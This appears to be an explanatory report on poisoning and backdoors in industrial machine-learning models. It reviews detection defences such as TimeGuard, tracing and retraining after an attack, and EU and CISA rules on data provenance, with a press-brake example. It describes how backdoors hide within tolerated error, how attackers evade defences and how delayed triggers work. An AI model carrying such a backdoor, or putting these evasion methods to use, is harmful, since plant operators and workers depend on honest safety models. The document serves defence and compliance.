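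A flow meter that reads 1% too high on the inflow produces an error of 2.5 millimetres in ten minutes, which nobody would investigate, but 360 millimetres in a day. An attacker can hide a slow change within the error tolerated over short periods, as in the gradual poisoning of a retrained detector. Checking the total over a whole day reveals the drift but doesn't distinguish a compromised level sensor from an ordinary meter error, so somebody has to measure the tank by hand from time to time.

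Neighbouring sensors provide a similar check. The two bearings of a pump usually warm up together, and a fault in one often causes vibration in the other. Operators can learn how closely such readings normally agree and keep any that disagree out of training until someone has checked them. The comparison needs reliable capture times, since a clock that is off by ten minutes can make readings from two untampered sensors disagree.

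Agreement between two sensors proves little if the same fault or attacker can affect both. Two sensors from one supplier may run the same software, so a single malicious update could lower both readings by the same amount. Sensors in one room are exposed to the same heat, and sensors on one gateway depend on the same computer. A good record of origin shows these links, so the plant can choose pairs with different suppliers and gateways, and repeat the with-and-without test by site, supplier and software version as well as by device. If all ten vibration sensors have the same bad software, the plant will need an outside instrument to detect it.

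### Defences that need no record of origin

Other defences look for poison in the data itself. *SAGE* (2026) compares each training example with a small set of examples already verified as clean or poisoned. An earlier method needed people to verify 20% of the training data, or 10,000 pictures for one common benchmark. A plant that has never caught an attacker would struggle to build even a small set, because it has no poisoned examples to verify.

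In *TIMEGUARD*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) study backdoors in forecasting models, which matter more to industry. They adapted 13 existing defences, most of which helped little. Attackers typically alter only some of the variables, so methods that judge all the variables at one moment together can miss the change. The defences that did help needed verified clean data.

TimeGuard checks each variable separately for two signs of poisoning. A backdoor trains the model to predict a false future from a trigger, but not to recover the trigger from that future. TimeGuard therefore trains a second model to work backwards in time and flags stretches of data that this model reconstructs badly. It also flags stretches that closely resemble many others, because a backdoor needs a cluster of similar examples to work. Training starts with the data that passes both checks, and TimeGuard gradually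 adds more, up to half of the total.

The main tests used road-traffic data. The strongest attack altered 30% of the variables at 3% of the time points. The last column below shows how far forecasts made with the trigger present were from what the attacker wanted, so a higher number is better.

| Training | Error on ordinary data | Distance from the attacker's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 17.58 | |
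| Attack, no defence | 17.61 | 14.20 |
| Attack, best older defence | 18.97 | 22.40 |
| Attack, TimeGuard | 18.05 | 39.30 |

The backdoor raised the error on ordinary data by only 0.2%. Comparing the error on such data for models trained with and without the poisoned source would almost certainly miss the backdoor, even with a perfect record of origin.

TimeGuard's result is strong, but a forecast can be far from the attacker's target and still be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues say TimeGuard can partly recover the true trend. On data from electricity transformers, TimeGuard barely beat the best older defence (1.44 against 1.42, up from 0.81 with no defence), although that defence needs clean data and TimeGuard doesn't. The error on ordinary data also rose by about 14% there. Training on the traffic data took 58% longer than without a defence.

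The researchers also tested TimeGuard against an attacker who knows how it works and makes the poisoned stretches less alike. TimeGuard still doubled the distance from the attacker's forecast, from 15.3 to 30.6. The researchers acknowledge that it would work less well against a trigger that looks like a common pattern, such as a steady rise. Attacks are also becoming more flexible. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor whose effect appears after a chosen delay.

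The attacker in the traffic tests overwrote stored values, so signatures made at capture would have exposed the changes directly. TimeGuard is more useful when an old archive was never signed, or when the attacker fed the pattern in through the sensors. It can find a few bad stretches in a sensor's mostly clean data, which the with-and-without method is likely to miss. But it doesn't identify who or what produced them, and the TimeGuard paper recommends using it alongside other measures such as provenance.

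### Tracing the damage and retraining

Once the plant knows that sensor 7 is bad, it has to find every model trained on the sensor's readings. It can follow the signed links described by Stokes and colleagues from the readings to the averaged files, the training sets and finally the models. An investigation can also start with a model's mistake, such as classifying a failing pump as healthy. *Poison Forensics* (2021) describes a way to work out which training examples caused such a mistake. The plant can then use the record of origin to trace those examples to the device.

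The search has to include models built from other models. Engineers often start training from an earlier version to save time, and *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) warns that a poisoned model can enter training this way. As with the language-model backdoors, further training may not remove the errors, so a model that never used sensor 7's data may still need replacing if it was built from one that did. The same applies to alarm thresholds and test sets that the plant derived from the sensor's readings.

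The plant can then go back to the last data set from before the attack, or rebuild the current one without sensor 7. Going back is quicker and safer if nobody knows what else the attacker touched, but it loses everything the unaffected sensors have recorded since, which rebuilding would keep. Either way, the plant should retrain from fresh random values or from a model it knows was trained before the attack.

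Full retraining is the most reliable way to repair a poisoned model. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a study of models that summarise text, uses it as the upper limit for recovery, though it needs much more computing than other methods. One less demanding alternative is to split the data into ten parts, train a model on each and retrain only the models whose part contained poison. This works best if the plant divides the data by origin and keeps each site's data in one part, so that a bad site means retraining only one model. Shuffling the data first would spread that site's readings across all ten parts, and every model would need retraining.

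For a small industrial model, missing records are likely to be a bigger obstacle than computing time. The plant needs the following:

| Record | What the plant uses it for |
|---|---|
| Device, site, supplier, software version and capture time for each batch of readings | Selecting the suspect data |
| Inputs, script and settings for each processing step | Finding averages and joined files that contain it |
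| Exact contents of every training, validation and test set | Finding the affected data sets |
| Training code, settings, random starting values and parent model | Finding derived models and repeating the training |
| The machines on which each model version runs | Replacing the bad versions |

Faraj and colleagues note that in wireless sensor networks, records of origin grow quickly as data passes from node to node, which uses up scarce storage and bandwidth. Such a network may have to record only the original sensor and the gateway.

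The plant also has to keep the data itself, including raw readings and old training sets. A hash can confirm that a backup matches the original, but nobody can rebuild a deleted data set from its hash.

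## What laws and security agencies ask for

Keeping records this detailed costs money, and many plants will do it only if a law or a customer requires it. The most relevant official texts are two sets of voluntary guidance from security agencies and two binding EU laws. The agencies published guidance on AI data security in May 2025 and on AI in operational technology, the systems that run plants, in December 2025. The laws are the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, and their duties on data and tampering fall mainly on companies that make or supply certain systems for use in the EU.

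| Text | Binding? | Protection from poisoning | Records of origin | Cryptographic signing | Evidence that captured data is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI data security guidance, May 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, through checks before training |
| Operational technology guidance, December 2025 | No | Yes, briefly | Only logs of access and changes | No | No |
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, where appropriate | Yes | No | Partly, because data must be as free of errors as possible |
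| Machinery Regulation | Yes, from 20 January 2027 | Indirectly, for safety-critical software and data | Only for interventions and software versions | No | No |

None of the four texts mentions signing data at capture, and the 2026 amendments to the AI Act didn't add it. The EU's tachograph regulation is stricter and requires both signed records and a second source of motion data.

### Advice to sign data and keep a ledger

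*AI Data Security* comes closest to recommending notarisation. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), only encourages defence suppliers, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guide.

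The agencies recommend that developers sign the original data and that anyone who revises it signs the revision, using quantum-resistant signatures. They also recommend a signed, append-only ledger of changes, so that no single party can alter the data unnoticed and investigators can trace malicious changes to their source. A log with outside witnesses would serve both purposes well.

According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), maliciously modified data is one of three main risks in the guidance, along with weaknesses in the data supply chain and data drift. To counter malicious changes, the agencies advise developers to use signatures and also to search the data for anomalies and remove suspicious points before training. Signature checks alone would have missed the most harmful data in the water-plant benchmark, because its signatures would have been valid.

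The advice doesn't define what counts as the original data, which is its weak point for a plant. A plant could export two years of readings from its historian, sign the file and treat it as the original, even if an intruder had already changed some of the readings. Industrial users should treat the reading at the gateway or, if possible, in the sensor as the original.

### Advice for the plant itself

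Nine agencies from seven countries wrote CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It deals directly with plants but has much less on the integrity of training data, for which it refers readers to the May guidance. The agencies mention poisoning only twice, telling operators to include it in their threat models and to protect their data from "intentional or inadvertent data poisoning". This is a wider use of the term than Vassilev and colleagues allow.

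Most of the agencies' advice on data is about who controls it. They say operators should know where their training data is, who can view or change it, and how vendors use it. In their example about predicting generator failures, the operator logs every access and every change to the collected data. Such a log would expose an administrator who changed a value from 71.4 to 61.4, unless the administrator could also edit the log, and the agencies don't suggest signing it.

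The security agencies suggest that staff learn to check a model's output against other sensors or their own senses. The same check would work on training data, but the agencies don't suggest using it there.

The agencies warn about poisoning in threat models, but they also advise operators to keep updating their models with new plant data. This advice could help an attacker, since Kravchik and colleagues used this kind of retraining to hide attacks. A plant that follows it should test each update on older, signed data before installing it.

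### Which industrial systems the AI Act reaches

Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, and most industrial AI isn't high-risk. In a plant, the high-risk category mainly covers AI used as a safety component, either in critical infrastructure or in a product that needs an outside assessment before sale.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and narrowed the category of safety components. AI that a company uses solely for non-safety aspects of performance or quality control is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A model that predicts bearing failures to save on repairs is therefore normally outside the strict rules. It may fall within them if the plant also relies on it to stop a pump from spraying hot acid.

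The amendments also postponed the rules because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They moved machinery out of the group of products to which Articles 10 and 15 apply directly.

| AI system | Where the data rules come from | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | AI Act, directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component in a lift, pressure equipment or equipment for explosive atmospheres, if the product needs outside assessment | AI Act, directly | 2 August 2028 |
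| Safety component in machinery that needs outside assessment | New requirements in the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Maintenance or quality control with no bearing on safety | Neither law has specific rules on training data | None |

The AI Act leaves a gap for attack detectors like those in the SWaT experiments. A recital, part of the Act's introductory explanation, excludes components of critical infrastructure that serve only cybersecurity. A water company could therefore train its detector on an archive full of mislabelled attacks without breaching Article 10, even though the detector helps keep the water safe.

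Systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. The amendments don't settle whether retraining on new data counts as a significant design change. If it doesn't, a manufacturer could keep retraining an old model on poorly documented data for years.

### What Articles 10 and 15 require

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers data governance. The provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, must manage "data collection processes and the origin of data" (quoted in Davenport, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*). The provider must also deal with labelling, cleaning and gaps in the data. The Act assigns the documentation to the provider, although VDE, a German engineering association, assigns it to the deployer, the company that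 uses the system. A plant that builds a safety system for its own use is also a provider.

The summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page describes the required data as "free of errors". The Act only requires this to the best extent possible, which is more realistic for a plant with thousands of sensors. Of the four texts, it still comes closest to imposing a legal duty to show that readings are true. A provider could use second sensors, calibration records and spot checks of labels as evidence, but not a signature, which doesn't show that a reading is true.

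Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist cyberattacks, and it names data poisoning. The law firm Lewis Silkin points out that the protective measures must be appropriate to the risk and need to address poisoning only "where appropriate". A provider has to decide which measures to use and be able to defend the choice. Signing the data would be a reasonable measure against an intruder in the archive, but the Act doesn't require it.

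The requirement that systems resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter how they work fits outsiders better than insiders. A technician whose job is to label recordings, and who labels some falsely, is neither unauthorised nor obviously a third party. Article 10 would still require the provider to look for the resulting errors, so the gap may not matter much in practice.

Holistic AI's *Recital 67* reproduces a passage of the Act that allows providers to use certified outside services, including checks of data set integrity, to meet the data rules. A notarisation company could sell such a service, but it would cover only part of Article 10. The 2026 amendments confirm that regulators will treat a system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on digital products. Nemko Digital, which tests products,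 says the Cyber Resilience Act will apply in full from 11 December 2027.

### Evidence of intervention in machinery

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions explains that a correction changed the original date of 14 January, which some older articles give.

Section 1.1.9 of the regulation's third annex requires manufacturers to identify the software and data that are critical to a machine's safety, and to protect them from accidental or intentional corruption. The regulation never mentions training-data poisoning. The requirement would clearly cover the finished model in a machine's safety system. It's less clear whether it covers the training data on the manufacturer's servers, because the section describes how to design the machine.

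The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, legitimate or not. Such evidence could expose some poisoning that a notarised archive misses. If someone changes the range of a machine's temperature transmitter, as in the pump example, a record of the change would show when the false readings began. But if the transmitter isn't part of the machine, or someone cools the probe instead, there may be no such record.

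Section 1.2.1 requires the control system to be able to keep a log of interventions and of new safety software versions for five years after each upload. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also keep data on their safety-related decisions for one year. The regulation requires both records only so that manufacturers can prove compliance when an authority asks. It gives a customer who suspects poisoning no right to see them, so customers should put that right in the purchase contract.

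A five-year log is also too short for a model that trains on 20 years of readings. A manufacturer that wants to connect old readings with old interventions has to keep both for as long as it uses the data. The regulation requires protection for critical data but doesn't specify signatures or any other method. An intruder who can change the transmitter's range may also be able to delete the log entry. Signing the log and sending its root to an outside witness would reveal the deletion.

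The European Commission has until August 2028 to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on data and poisoning. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational safety, notes that harmonised machinery standards on AI aren't available yet. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act. Nemko Digital mentions a draft standard, prEN 50742, as future guidance on protection against corruption. A technical standard would be better than a law for specifying where a machine should sign its readings.

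### A press maker retrains its brake monitor

Suppose a company has sold 400 industrial presses. A light curtain stops each press when a hand breaks its beam, and the brake normally takes about 150 milliseconds to stop the ram. If stopping takes more than 200 milliseconds, the curtain is too close to the ram to protect the operator. A model estimates the brake's condition from stopping times, temperature and load, and locks the press when the brake is no longer safe.

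The manufacturer retrains the model every year on readings from its customers' presses. The customers' technicians inspect the brakes and label them "good" or "worn". One customer owns 40 of the presses, and their sensors overstate stopping times by 60 milliseconds because of a fault or sabotage. The technicians correctly label these brakes "good", so the retrained model may learn that a good brake can take 210 milliseconds. It may then no longer lock presses elsewhere whose brakes really are that slow. In the extra 60 milliseconds, a hand moving at 2 metres a second travels 12 centimetres.

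Every reading has a valid signature from the right gateway. The manufacturer retrains the model in March 2029, after all the dates above. Whether the strictest rules apply depends partly on whether a model retrained at the manufacturer's headquarters counts as self-evolving, which is debatable. The table assumes that such a model does count as self-evolving, and that the Commission's new machinery rules closely follow the AI Act.

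| Record | Text that calls for it | What notarisation contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Which presses the readings came from and how the manufacturer collected them | May 2025 guidance, new machinery rules | Evidence of the gateway's key and the latest possible date |
| Signatures on the original data and each revision | May 2025 guidance | The whole record |
| Labelling and cleaning methods, known errors and gaps | New machinery rules | Evidence that nobody has altered the documents since |
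| Permitted uses of the customers' data, and who accessed or changed it | December 2025 guidance | Evidence that nobody has altered the agreement or the log since |
| Interventions in each press and its safety software versions | Machinery Regulation | The same, once the press has recorded them |
| Safety-related decisions from the past year | Machinery Regulation | The same |
| Risk assessment and tests of the retrained model | Machinery Regulation, new machinery rules | Evidence of which data and model version the manufacturer tested |

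Notarisation alone wouldn't satisfy any of the four texts. It would meet more of the May guidance than of the other three, but the manufacturer would still have to check the data, control access to it and store it securely. A signature showing where a reading came from also wouldn't give the manufacturer permission to use it, and under the December guidance the customers could object to the training itself. The agencies warn that operators may not want vendors to train AI on their data, and advise operators to set limits in a data usage policy.

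The new machinery rules would probably require the manufacturer to look for errors in the data. The manufacturer could compare stopping times by customer, or retrain the model leaving out one customer's data at a time, as Baracaldo and colleagues did with devices. Forty presses with good brakes that all stop 60 milliseconds slow should stand out, but somebody still has to make the comparison and visit the customer.

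An outside body may never examine the retrained model. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change to a machine already in use generally needs a new assessment only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan the change and it adds enough risk to require significant new protection. The manufacturer has planned its annual retraining from the start and thinks the new version is safe, so it has to catch the poisoning in its own tests.

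The most useful rule for this case, section 1.2.1, concerns safety limits rather than signatures. It requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. If the manufacturer puts a fixed limit of 200 milliseconds outside the model, a press whose brake takes 210 milliseconds to stop the ram will lock regardless of what the model has learned. The 40 presses with bad sensors would lock too, although their brakes are good, and an engineer would soon come to find out why. If a sensor reported stopping times that were too short, the limit wouldn't help, and the press would need a second way to measure how long the ram takes to stop.
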